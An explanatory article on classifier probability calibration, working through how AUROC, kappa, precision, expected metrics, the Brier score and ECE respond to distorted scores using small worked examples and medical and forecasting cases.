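# Probability calibration of classifiers and its effect on ranking and on metrics such as AUROC and kappa

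## What is computed from a classifier's scores?

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes, such as tumours into malignant and benign. When there are two classes, the class of interest is conventionally called "positive" and the other "negative". Most classifiers work in two stages (Ferrer, 2022, *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*). First the program gives each case a number, called its score. Then a separate rule, usually a cut-off, turns the score into a decision.

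The scores discussed here lie between 0 and 1, and the classifier's builder presents them as probabilities that a case is positive. Many classifiers' scores are not accurate as probabilities. Probability calibration is the study of whether they are, and of how to correct them if they aren't. Roughly, a classifier is calibrated if about 80% of the cases with scores near 0.8 turn out to be positive (the example comes from *Probability calibration*, a chapter in the manual of scikit-learn, a widely used Python library).

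Some standard measures of a classifier's quality are exactly the same whether its scores are accurate probabilities or wildly distorted ones. Others become very inaccurate when the scores are distorted, and a few may or may not be affected, depending on how they are computed. Defining the measures and working through an example small enough to check on paper helps show why.

### Odds, logits and thresholds

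The odds of a probability p are p/(1 − p). A probability of 0.8 has odds of 4, meaning four positives for every negative. A probability of 0.5 has odds of 1, and 0.2 has odds of 1/4. The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, which is 1.39, 0 and −1.39 for these probabilities.

These scales are useful because the probability scale compresses differences near 0 and 1. For example, going from 0.98 to 0.99 roughly doubles the odds, from 49 to 99. Logits range from minus infinity to plus infinity, and a probability of 0.5 has a logit of 0. Several common distortions of a score that are curved on the probability scale become straight lines on the logit scale.

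A threshold is the cut-off in the second stage: cases that score at or above it are predicted positive, and the rest negative. Software usually defaults to 0.5, which makes sense if both kinds of error are equally bad, but often they aren't. For calibrated scores, the threshold that minimises the average cost is the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a false alarm plus that of a miss. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which false alarms cost four times as much as misses, so the threshold is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8.

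Medicine tends to use low thresholds. The ADNEX model estimates, before surgery, the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses it as a running example, with a commonly recommended threshold of 10%. That threshold means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each advanced operation on a malignant tumour.

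### The confusion matrix and what people derive from it

Once a threshold has produced decisions and the true classes are known, every case falls into one of four cells. Together the cells make up the confusion matrix. For ADNEX at the 10% threshold, on 894 women of whom 434 had a malignant tumour, the cells were:

| | Tumour malignant | Tumour benign |
|---|---|---|
| Score at or above 0.1 | 414 true positives | 164 false positives |
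| Score below 0.1 | 20 false negatives | 296 true negatives |

Accuracy is the share of decisions that are correct, here 710/894, or 0.79. Precision is the share of predicted positives that are actually positive, here 414/578, or 0.72. Recall is the share of actual positives that the classifier identified, here 414/434, or 0.95. Lowering the threshold raises recall or leaves it unchanged, and usually lowers precision.

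F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It equals 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), which is 0.82 for ADNEX. The formula omits true negatives, so F1 changes if the class labelled "positive" is swapped, a property that Van Calster and colleagues criticize. If "benign" is the positive class in the table above, the same decisions on the same women have an F1 of 0.76.

Cohen's kappa starts from a different worry. Suppose 95% of cases are negative, and a useless classifier predicts "negative" every time. Its accuracy is 0.95. Kappa corrects for this by asking how much agreement between predictions and true classes would arise by chance, given only how often each class occurs on either side:

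kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is just accuracy. To get chance agreement, multiply the share of predicted positives by the share of real positives, do the same for the negatives, and add the two products. For the useless classifier that gives 0 × 0.05 + 1 × 0.95 = 0.95, so kappa is zero, as it should be. For ADNEX, chance agreement is about 0.50 and kappa about 0.59. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and negative values mean worse than chance. (The psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced the statistic in 1960 to compare two human raters. Evaluating a classifier with it treats the true labels as the second rater.)

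### AUROC

Unlike everything so far, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. The curve plots recall against the share of negatives wrongly flagged as the threshold falls from 1 to 0. Hanley and McNeil, in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, showed that the area has a much simpler interpretation: it equals the probability that a randomly chosen diseased patient ranks above a randomly chosen healthy one.

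AUROC is an average over every pair of one positive case and one negative case. A pair counts as 1 if the positive case has the higher score, 0 if it has the lower score and one half if they tie. Counting ties as one half amounts to breaking them at random, as *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information* (2020) explains. A score that carries no information has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ordering has an AUROC of 1. ADNEX reached 0.91. If the data contain only positives or only negatives, there are no pairs, so AUROC is undefined.

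### Example A

Now for a case with no software and no patients. Imagine a population of four equally large groups. The true chance of being positive is 0.9 for members of the first group, 0.6 for the second, 0.3 for the third and 0.2 for the fourth. A classifier can tell which group a case belongs to, but nothing finer, and it gives each case its group's true chance as a score. Take ten cases per group, with positives in exactly the expected proportions:

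| Group | Score | Positives | Negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 9 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 2 | 8 |

There are 20 positives and 20 negatives, so the base rate (the share of positives in the population) is 0.5, and the AUROC is computed over 20 × 20 = 400 pairs of one positive and one negative.

- Each of the 9 positives in group 1 outranks the 19 negatives in the lower groups and ties with 1. That contributes 9 × 19.5 = 175.5.
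- Each of the 6 positives in group 2 outranks 15 negatives and ties with 4, contributing 6 × 17 = 102.
- Each of the 3 positives in group 3 outranks 8 and ties with 7, contributing 3 × 11.5 = 34.5.
- The 2 positives in group 4 outrank nobody and tie with 8 negatives each, contributing 2 × 4 = 8.

The total is 320, and 320/400 = 0.80. That is the AUROC.

To compute kappa, we set the threshold at 0.5. Groups 1 and 2 become predicted positives, with 15 true positives and 5 false positives. Groups 3 and 4 become predicted negatives, with 5 false negatives and 15 true negatives. Observed agreement is 30/40 = 0.75. Half the predictions and half the cases are positive, so chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. Kappa is therefore (0.75 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.50. Precision, recall and F1 all happen to equal 0.75.

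The ranking can't do better than 0.80 with this information. The classifier already scores each group by its exact chance of being positive, and its remaining mistakes occur because each group contains both positives and negatives.

### Three uses of the same number

People use a classifier's scores in different ways, and often in several ways at once without saying so. For example, *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models as judges of whether another model's answer contains a hallucination, such as a claim that is false or that its source doesn't support. Each judge returned a probability of hallucination for each answer.

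A classifier's scores can be used to rank cases. A human reviewer with time for a hundred answers would read the hundred with the highest scores, and for that purpose only the ranking matters. AUROC measures how good the ranking is. Scores can also be used to make decisions by applying a threshold. Liu and colleagues flagged an answer when its probability exceeded 0.5. Precision, recall, F1 and kappa are computed from such decisions, so a score affects them only by whether it falls above or below the threshold.

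The third use is to treat the score as a probability. Someone might add up the scores to predict how many answers contain hallucinations, or accept a verdict without checking because the judge's confidence in it is above 0.9. This use depends most directly on calibration, and the scores can be poorly calibrated. Liu and colleagues found that one judge, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, gave its chosen verdict a probability of at least 0.9 in 65% of its decisions, but only 77% of those verdicts were correct.

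This split matches an older grouping of performance metrics. *Threshold Choice Methods* (2011) describes more than a dozen metrics grouped into three families by how they correlate. Some reflect the quality of the classification (accuracy), some the quality of the ranking (AUROC), and some the quality of the probability estimates (the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome).

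Scores that work well for one use may not work for another. Van Calster and colleagues imagine dividing all of ADNEX's probabilities by 100. The ranking and the AUROC of 0.91 would not change, but every score would be at most 0.01. No woman would reach the 10% threshold, so using the model would direct even the patients at highest risk away from advanced surgery. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) describes a hypothetical classifier that scores every positive case just above 0.5 and every negative case just below it. It ranks the cases perfectly and, at a threshold of 0.5, classifies every case correctly. But its scores are very poor probability estimates, because they put every case near 50% when no case is that uncertain.

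### Measured and expected metrics

All the metrics calculated above compare predictions with true labels. We call metrics of this kind measured metrics.

Labels are often missing, however. They may cost too much to collect, or arrive long after anyone could act on them. In that situation it's tempting to let the scores stand in for the labels. If the classifier gives a case 0.9, treat it as nine-tenths of a positive and one-tenth of a negative. Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Estimation in Binary Classification Using Calibrated Confidence*, build a whole confusion matrix this way:

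- expected true positives = the sum of the scores of the predicted positives
- expected false positives = the sum of (1 − score) over the predicted positives
- expected false negatives = the sum of the scores of the predicted negatives
- expected true negatives = the sum of (1 − score) over the predicted negatives

A metric computed from such sums is an expected metric, the average value it would take if labels were drawn at random from the classifier's probabilities. For precision, this is expected true positives divided by predicted positives, because the scores and the threshold fix the denominator. Ratios with a random denominator, such as recall, take more work to compute. *Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022) uses the same four sums to estimate an F1 score without ground truth.

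In example A, the predicted positives are ten cases at 0.9 and ten at 0.6, so the expected number of true positives is 9 + 6 = 15, which matches the table. Expected precision is 15/20 = 0.75, which equals the measured precision. Real data would scatter around these values, but Kivimäki and colleagues prove that averaging the scores gives unbiased estimates of the true frequencies in the four cells. Their proof assumes that the classifier is perfectly calibrated on the data it is now applied to.

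That assumption is important because an expected metric is calculated from the scores alone, without comparing them to the actual labels as a measured metric does. If the scores are wrong, the calculation will not reveal it.

### Distorting the scores without changing the order

We can see what happens when the assumption fails by distorting the classifier's scores in example A in three ways. The four groups keep their true chances of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the scores change. The first distortion squares the odds, so group 1's true odds of 9 become 81, giving a score of 81/82 = 0.988. The second takes the square root of the odds, and the third triples them.

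| True chance | Overconfident (odds squared) | Underconfident (square root of odds) | Shifted upward (odds tripled) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.988 | 0.75 | 0.964 |
| 0.6 | 0.692 | 0.551 | 0.818 |
| 0.3 | 0.155 | 0.396 | 0.5625 |
| 0.2 | 0.059 | 0.333 | 0.429 |

Doubling every logit produces the overconfident scores, which are too close to 0 and 1. Halving every logit produces the underconfident scores, which are too close to 0.5. Adding about 1.10 to every logit produces the shifted scores, which are all too high.

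*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) uses the same doubling for its own artificial example of an overconfident classifier, and real judges come close to it. One way to measure the spread of a classifier's scores is to fit a straight line that predicts the true logit from the reported one. The slope is 1 for a calibrated classifier and 0.5 for the squared odds above. Liu and colleagues found median slopes between 0.54 and 0.58 for three of their judges, and 0.44 and 0.36 for the two GPT-6 models, which are therefore more overconfident than the example. A sixth judge, at 0.96, had almost exactly the right spread. In the ovarian cancer data, the slope for ADNEX was 0.93, close to the ideal, but its probabilities were too low on average, and correcting them would require multiplying the odds by roughly 2.2. This is the same kind of shift as the one in the table, but with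 the opposite sign.

Measured AUROC is 0.80 for all four versions of the classifier. There's no need to redo the sum. Each distortion is strictly increasing, so a case that outscored another still outscores it, and cases that tied still tie. Every one of the 400 pairs contributes what it did before, which is also how *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) proves the general result. (The word "strictly" matters. A distortion that gave two groups the same score would create new ties, and the AUROC could move.)

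The decisions, however, might change. Squaring the odds or taking their square root leaves odds of 1 unchanged, so no group crosses the 0.5 threshold and measured kappa stays at 0.50. Tripling the odds raises group 3's score to 0.5625, which is above the threshold. The classifier then predicts 30 of the 40 cases to be positive, 18 of them correctly, and 8 of the other 10 are true negatives. Observed agreement falls to 26/40 = 0.65, chance agreement is still 0.5, and kappa drops to 0.30. Anyone who knew about the shift could restore the original decisions by moving the threshold to 0.75, because tripling the odds turns a true probability of 0.5 into a score of 0.75.

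Overconfident and underconfident scores give different expected metrics even when they lead to the same decisions. At the 0.5 threshold, the expected precision is (0.988 + 0.692)/2 = 0.84 for the overconfident scores and 0.65 for the underconfident ones. Measured precision is 0.75 in both cases, because both versions flag the same twenty people. The same distortions also affect an AUROC or a kappa computed from the scores alone, so the direction and size of each error need to be worked out.

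## What does it mean for probabilities to be calibrated?

The rough definition used so far, "about 80% of the cases with scores near 0.8", is too loose to prove anything with. Write S for the score of a randomly chosen case and Y for its true class, with 1 for positive and 0 for negative. A classifier is calibrated if, for every score s that it gives,

P(Y = 1 | S = s) = s

The left side is the share of positives among all cases with score s. The original classifier in example A meets this condition by construction. The overconfident version doesn't, because it gives 0.988 to a group in which only 90% are positive.

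Calibration is defined over groups of cases, so no single case can confirm or refute it. A dry day after an 80% forecast of rain doesn't make the forecast wrong. You have to check how often it rained over a long run of days with that forecast. Weather forecasters were making such checks long before anyone trained a classifier. In 1920 Cleve Hallenbeck sorted 123 percentage forecasts of rain into ten bins and compared each bin with how often it had rained. Silva Filho and colleagues note that it rained on 8 of the 15 occasions when the forecast was between 40% and 49%, or 53% of the time, so these forecasts were a little low. The US National Weather Service began a nationwide programme of rain probabilities for the public in 1965, according to *Probability Forecasting in Meteorology* (1984).

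### More than two classes

With three or more classes, a classifier gives each case a list of probabilities that add up to 1. There are at least three things one could then ask of the list:

- Top-class calibration (often "confidence calibration") concerns only the largest probability. When it is 0.7, the predicted class should be correct 70% of the time.
- Class-by-class calibration takes one class at a time. Of all the cases with a probability of 0.3 for class 2, 30% should belong to class 2, whatever the rest of the list looks like.
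- Full calibration concerns the whole list. Among cases with the list (0.7, 0.1, 0.2), the three classes should occur 70%, 10% and 20% of the time.

Full calibration implies the other two. The reverse is false, as an example with 40 cases from Silva Filho and colleagues demonstrates:

| Cases | Predicted probabilities for classes 1, 2, 3 | Actual number in classes 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 4, 2, 4 |
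| 10 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 3, 4, 3 |
| 10 | 0.4, 0.6, 0.0 | 5, 5, 0 |
| 10 | 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 | 2, 7, 1 |

The classifier gives class 1 a probability of 0.3 in twenty cases (the top and bottom rows), and 4 + 2 = 6 of them, or 30%, belong to that class. It gives class 1 a probability of 0.4 in another twenty, and 3 + 5 = 8 of them, or 40%, belong to it. The same holds for classes 2 and 3, so the classifier is calibrated class by class. But it is not fully calibrated, because no row's actual proportions match its predicted probabilities. It also fails top-class calibration, because the largest probability in the top two rows is 0.4, but the predicted class is correct in only 4 + 3 = 7 of those 20 cases, or 35%.

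It is easier for a classifier to be calibrated for its top class but not class by class than the reverse. Suppose a classifier predicts probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for three classes in every case, and the true proportions are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. Its top-class calibration is perfect, but its probabilities for the other two classes are each off by 0.2. So neither of the two weaker conditions implies the other, although Silva Filho and colleagues rank class-by-class calibration as the stronger and describe their own example as a rare exception.

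Even with two classes, top-class calibration can hide errors in the scores. Suppose ten cases score 0.8, of which 9 are positive, and ten score 0.2, of which 3 are positive. Every score is 0.1 too low. But the classifier's confidence in its predicted class is always 0.8, and it is correct in 9 + 7 = 16 of the 20 cases, or 80%. The errors cancel because the check pools predicted positives with predicted negatives. Checking the two groups separately would reveal them.

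### Four levels of calibration in medicine

Medical statisticians have their own set of increasingly strict definitions for models that estimate a patient's risk. Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues distinguish mean, weak, moderate and strong calibration in *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined*.

Mean calibration requires only that the average score equal the base rate. The upward-shifted scores in example A fail this test because they average 0.69, while the base rate is 0.5.

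Weak calibration also requires the scores to have the right spread, meaning that the line predicting the true logit from the reported one has a slope of 1. The line's intercept, estimated with the slope fixed at 1, should be 0, and a negative intercept means that the scores are too high on average. The shifted scores in example A have a slope of 1 and an intercept of −1.10. Real models can have errors in both slope and intercept. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe a model of coronary artery disease, built on data from 18 European and American centres, that had a slope of 0.63 and an intercept of −1.04 on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck. Its predictions were too spread out, and the predicted odds were too high on average by a factor of about 2.8.

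Moderate calibration is the binary definition at the start of this section. Strong calibration is stricter still, requiring the score to equal the true share of positives for every combination of predictor values, such as 60-year-old women with a given blood pressure and family history.

Each level of calibration implies the ones below it, but a model can reach one level without reaching the next. Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues simulated patients whose risk depended on the logarithm of a biomarker, then fitted a logistic regression that used the raw biomarker instead. On the data used for fitting, the calibration slope and intercept were perfect, as they always are for a standard logistic regression. The curve of actual against predicted risk was still off the diagonal, so the model was weakly but not moderately calibrated. In another simulation, they overstated the effects of two predictors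 and understated those of two others. The errors balanced out at every level of predicted risk, so moderate calibration was perfect, but the predicted risks for particular kinds of patient were wrong.

Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues think modellers should not aim for strong calibration, which they call utopian. Four predictors with three values each already make 81 kinds of patient. With 100 patients to check against, many kinds had only one patient, so their observed rate could only be 0 or 1. Even a correctly specified model, fitted on 10,000 patients and checked on another 10,000, was visibly miscalibrated for many kinds. Nearly perfect agreement took 10 million patients for fitting and another 10 million for checking.

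Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues prove that if a model is moderately calibrated and the threshold matches the relative harm of false alarms and misses, decisions based on the model are on average at least as good as treating everybody or treating nobody. This is a modest guarantee, because both are weak baselines. In the earlier example, the threshold is 0.8 because a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss. If the scores are calibrated, at least 80% of the cases at or above the threshold are positive, so flagging them does no more harm on average than ignoring them. Below the threshold, fewer than 80% are positive, so it's better to leave those cases alone.

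### Calibrated scores can be useless

The easiest way to be calibrated is to learn nothing about the cases. Give all 40 people in example A a score of 0.5. Half of them are positive, so the definition holds exactly, and yet the score can't tell any two people apart. Its AUROC is 0.5. Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, use this constant prediction to argue that calibration alone reveals little about how good a classifier is. (Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues use it to show that mean calibration is too weak, but it passes their moderate level as well.)

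A model can also rank people slightly better than another model but give much worse probabilities. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues cite a study of two million British patients that compared two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk. The AUROC was 0.776 for NICE Framingham and 0.771 for QRISK2. But NICE Framingham overestimated risk, while QRISK2 was well calibrated. At the usual 20% threshold, NICE Framingham would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, compared with 110 for QRISK2.

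Informative scores that are perfectly calibrated can still be wrong about every individual. *Novel Decompositions of Proper Scoring Rules for Classification* (Kull and Flach, 2015) gives an example with eight cases, two of which are certain to be positive while the other six each have a 0.5 chance. A model groups the two certain cases with two of the uncertain ones. The best single score for those four is 0.75, because three of them turn out positive, but none of the four had a 75% chance of being positive. The score is still calibrated, because calibration compares a score with the share of positives among cases that have that score, not with what one could have predicted from everything known about each case.

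This matters most when the lumped cases belong to recognisable groups. Go back to group 2 in example A, where everybody has a score of 0.6. Suppose half of them are women with a true chance of 0.8 and half are men with a true chance of 0.4. The score is calibrated over the whole population, and it is too low for every woman and too high for every man in the group. Calibration within subgroups rules this out by requiring

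P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = g) = s

for every score s and every subgroup g. If the condition holds in each subgroup, it holds overall, because the overall share of positives at a given score is a weighted average of the subgroups' shares. The women and men in group 2 show that the converse is false.

*Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* compares the model's calibration across patient groups defined by race, gender, hospital and type of insurance. A model can be calibrated for each race and each gender without being calibrated for every combination of the two, and finer divisions leave fewer patients in each group. Calibration within subgroups also doesn't show that a model is useful. A model that gave every woman the base rate for women and every man the base rate for men would be calibrated by gender, but it couldn't distinguish between patients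 of the same gender.

### Proper scoring rules

A calibrated score can be worthless if it doesn't tell cases apart, so we need a measure that rewards both. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau addressed a related problem in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). Under many marking schemes, a forecaster could get a better mark by "playing the system" than by reporting an honest opinion. Brier proposed a scheme that removes this incentive.

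It is what we'd now call a proper scoring rule. This is a loss on probabilities whose expected value is lowest when the forecaster reports the true probability. If no other report does equally well, the rule is strictly proper. For the Brier score, suppose the true chance is p and the reported score is s. The loss is (1 − s)² if the case is positive and s² if it is negative, so the expected loss is

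p(1 − s)² + (1 − p)s² = p(1 − p) + (s − p)²

The forecaster has no control over the first term on the right. The second is zero when s = p and positive otherwise, so honesty is the best policy. (Brier added up the squared errors for both classes, rain and no rain, so his numbers are twice as large as these.)

Some reasonable-looking losses lack this property. One is the absolute difference between score and outcome. When the true chance is 0.6, reporting 0.6 has an expected loss of 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48, while reporting 1 has an expected loss of 0.4, so exaggerating the probability lowers the expected loss. The error rate is proper but not strictly proper, because at a threshold of 0.5, scores of 0.51 and 0.99 lead to the same decision.

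The main alternative to the Brier score is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. It is also strictly proper, but it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. If a forecaster gives an event zero probability and it happens, the loss is infinite. The two scores can therefore rank imperfect forecasters differently, as they do for the day-ahead solar flare forecasts compared in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023). The Korean Space Weather Agency's forecasts had a better Brier score than Trinity College Dublin's (0.184 against 0.193), but their average log loss was infinite, while Trinity's was 0.587.

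### Splitting the Brier score

A Brier score mixes two kinds of error, and it's possible to separate them exactly. Let c(s) be the share of positives among the cases with score s. Within that group the true chance is effectively c(s), so the formula above gives an average loss of

(s − c(s))² + c(s)(1 − c(s))

Averaging over all cases gives

Brier score = average of (s − c(s))² + average of c(s)(1 − c(s))

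The first part is calibration error, which is zero if and only if the scores are calibrated. The second is refinement error, which comes from positives and negatives sharing the same score. Replacing every score s with the correct c(s) would not remove it.

*The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) traces this two-part split to work by Sanders in 1963. Ten years later the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the refinement part again, in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973). Write π for the base rate. The average of c(s) is π, and the average of c(s)² is π² plus the variance of c(s). Refinement error is therefore π(1 − π) minus that variance, and

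Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + reliability

Uncertainty is π(1 − π), the Brier score from always predicting the base rate. Resolution is the variance of c(s), which measures how widely the groups' actual frequencies spread around the base rate. Reliability is another name for the calibration error, a misleading one because a large reliability term means unreliable scores.

In example A, uncertainty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The groups' true chances differ from the base rate by 0.4, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, so resolution is (0.16 + 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.09)/4 = 0.075. The original scores have no calibration error, which leaves a Brier score of 0.25 − 0.075 = 0.175. The overconfident scores differ from the true chances by about 0.088, 0.092, 0.145 and 0.141, and the average square of those gaps is 0.014. Here are those two versions with some others:

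| Scores | Calibration error | Resolution | Refinement error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (0.9, 0.6, 0.3, 0.2) | 0 | 0.075 | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| Overconfident | 0.014 | 0.075 | 0.175 | 0.189 |
| Underconfident | 0.013 | 0.075 | 0.175 | 0.188 |
| Shifted upward | 0.043 | 0.075 | 0.175 | 0.218 |
| 0.75 for groups 1 and 2, 0.25 for groups 3 and 4 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.5 for everybody | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

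The underconfident scores and the two-level scores are nearly tied. The underconfident scores separate all four groups but give them the wrong probabilities, whereas the two-level scores are calibrated but assign only two values to the four groups.

Other proper scoring rules split in the same way. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, proves this for any strictly proper rule and any finite number of classes. *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* (2026) extends the split to a broad family of losses for predicting averages. The overconfident scores have a log loss of 0.609, of which 0.082 is calibration error and 0.527 is refinement error.

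Some refinement error is avoidable in principle. Kull and Flach divide it into grouping loss, which comes from giving the same score to cases with different true chances, and irreducible loss, which would remain even with the best possible model. Their model gave 0.9 to the four cases for which the calibrated score was 0.75, and 0.3 to four for which it was 0.5. On the scale used here, its Brier score is 0.25, made up of 0.031 calibration error, 0.031 grouping loss and 0.188 irreducible loss. Recalibration could remove the calibration error, but removing the grouping loss would require a model that can distinguish cases with certain outcomes from those with uncertain ones.

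Ferrer and Ramos conclude that people should compare classifiers by proper scoring rules and reserve calibration measures for diagnosing a system they can fix. A somewhat miscalibrated classifier can be much more useful than a calibrated but uninformative one. In the table, for example, all three distorted versions beat the constant 0.5.

But a score averaged over thresholds can improve while decisions at a particular threshold get worse. Suppose the threshold is still 0.8, with a loss of 4 for each false alarm and 1 for each miss. With the original scores, we flag only group 1, which gives 1 false alarm and 11 misses, for a total loss of 15. With the constant 0.5, we flag nobody and miss all 20 positives, for a loss of 20. The shifted scores also put group 2 above the threshold, at 0.818, which gives 5 false alarms and 5 misses, for a loss of 25. So the shifted scores have a better Brier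 score than the constant, but using them for this decision is worse than flagging nobody. This can happen because, as Dimitriadis and colleagues explain, the Brier score weights all thresholds equally. If the losses are known, it is better to compare expected loss at the threshold that fits them, which is itself a proper scoring rule, though not a strictly proper one. If they aren't known, or differ between users, the guarantee that comes with calibration is worth having.

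### What a map of the scores cannot fix

The first four rows of the table have the same refinement error because applying a one-to-one function to the scores, such as squaring the odds, can't change it. Such a function doesn't affect which cases share a score. Each group of cases with the same score therefore keeps the same share of positives, and the average of c(s)(1 − c(s)) stays the same.

If the function gives two old scores the same new value, their groups merge. The merged group's share of positives is a weighted average of the old shares. Because the curve x(1 − x) bends downward, its value at an average is at least as large as the average of its values. Merging therefore raises refinement error, or leaves it unchanged if the groups had equal shares. For example, giving groups 3 and 4 a common score of 0.25 raises their contribution from 0.185 (the average of 0.21 and 0.16) to 0.25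 × 0.75 = 0.1875.

So no function of the scores alone can lower refinement error. Bröcker proves the same for every strictly proper scoring rule, and shows that adding randomness to the function doesn't help. Getting below 0.175 in example A would require new information about the people in each group.

A one-to-one function can still reverse the ranking. Replacing every score s with 1 − s does this but leaves resolution unchanged, because resolution depends on how much the proportion of positives differs between groups, regardless of which groups have higher scores. Prati and Johari (2026), in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, describe an extreme case, a classifier that gives 0 to every positive and 1 to every negative. It has the highest possible resolution, a calibration error of 1 and an AUROC of 0.

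These calculations were easy because example A has only four scores, with known frequencies. Most classifiers give nearly every case a different score. If all the scores in a sample are distinct, each group contains one case, and its share of positives is 0 or 1. Prati and Johari show that the whole Brier score then counts as calibration error and resolution equals uncertainty, even for a perfectly calibrated classifier. To estimate c(s) from real data, we therefore have to pool cases with similar scores or assume something about the shape of the curve.

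## How is miscalibration measured, and what do current classifiers show?

The oldest way to pool cases is to sort them into bins by score, as Hallenbeck did with his rain forecasts. A reliability diagram then plots the share of each bin's cases that were positive against the bin's average score. If a classifier is calibrated, its points lie close to the diagonal.

The overconfident version of example A has four points, with one bin per group:

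| Group | Mean score | Share positive | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.988 | 0.9 | 0.088 too high |
| 2 | 0.692 | 0.6 | 0.092 too high |
| 3 | 0.155 | 0.3 | 0.145 too low |
| 4 | 0.059 | 0.2 | 0.141 too low |

Groups 1 and 2 fall below the diagonal, and groups 3 and 4 above it. Underconfident scores produce the opposite pattern. With real data, a bin with few cases can land well off the diagonal by chance, so it helps to draw error bars, as *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) does.

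Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap weighted by how many cases each bin holds:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of all cases in the bin) × |mean score − share positive|

Each bin here holds a quarter of the cases, so ECE is (0.088 + 0.092 + 0.145 + 0.141)/4 = 0.117, an average error of about 12 percentage points. The absolute value removes the direction of the error, so the underconfident scores have nearly the same ECE, 0.107, although they need the opposite correction.

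Papers also use the name ECE for two quantities. The first, used above, bins the probability of the positive class. The second measures top-class calibration, comparing confidence in the predicted class with accuracy. Both give 0.117 for the overconfident scores. For the upward-shifted scores, the first gives 0.193 and the second, with ten equal-width bins, gives 0.079. In the second, groups 3 and 4 share a bin (their confidences are 0.5625 and 0.571), and their errors nearly cancel. Most studies of language models report the second.

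### How the bins change the answer

In *The Why and How of Classifier Calibration*, Flach gives eight rain forecasts: 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. It rained after the fourth and after the last three. With two bins of four forecasts, the mean forecasts are 0.25 and 0.75, which match how often it rained in each bin, so ECE is zero. If we divide the same forecasts into bins of two, two, three and one, ECE is 0.10, and with one forecast per bin it is 0.30.

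Splitting a bin never lowers ECE. Because ECE uses the absolute value of each bin's error, two errors of opposite sign cancel inside one bin but add up in separate bins. In overconfident example A, two bins divided at 0.5 still give 0.117, because both groups in each bin err in the same direction. Three bins divided at 0.1 and 0.7 put groups 2 and 3 together, and ECE drops to 0.070. A single bin gives 0.026. Dimitriadis and colleagues quote a warning that analysts can fudge their results through the choice of bins, on purpose or by accident.

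Finer bins don't expose every cancellation. If group 2 consists of women whose scores are too low and men whose scores are too high, finer bins can't separate them because they all have the same score. Lane describes a "grouping diagram" that addresses this by splitting the cases in each bin by their other features, choosing the split that makes the two halves differ most. This requires access to the features.

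Very small bins cause the opposite problem, making calibrated scores look miscalibrated. If we use the original, perfectly calibrated scores in example A to draw random labels for ten people per group, group 2 should have six positives but will often have five or eight. Every such deviation adds to ECE, which averages about 0.10 over repeated draws, almost as large as the true error of the overconfident scores. With 100 people per group the average falls to 0.033, and with 1,000 to 0.010, but it never reaches the correct value of zero.

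*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found in simulations that this upward bias is worst for perfectly calibrated models. Their true gap in every bin is zero, so noise in either direction makes ECE larger. When a bin has a large true gap, noise sometimes enlarges the observed gap and sometimes shrinks it, so much of it averages out. The bias can lead someone to pick the wrong recalibration method.

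### Better estimators

Lane counts 82 major calibration metrics, and about ten new ones have appeared each year since a 2017 paper drew attention to miscalibrated neural networks. The metrics for classifiers fall into four families, based on single cases (the Brier score is one), bins, smooth or fitted curves, and running totals.

The smallest change is to give each bin the same number of cases. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* found that these equal-mass bins were more accurate than equal-width bins for every binned estimator it tested. It also proposed using as many bins as possible while the share of positives still rises from each bin to the next.

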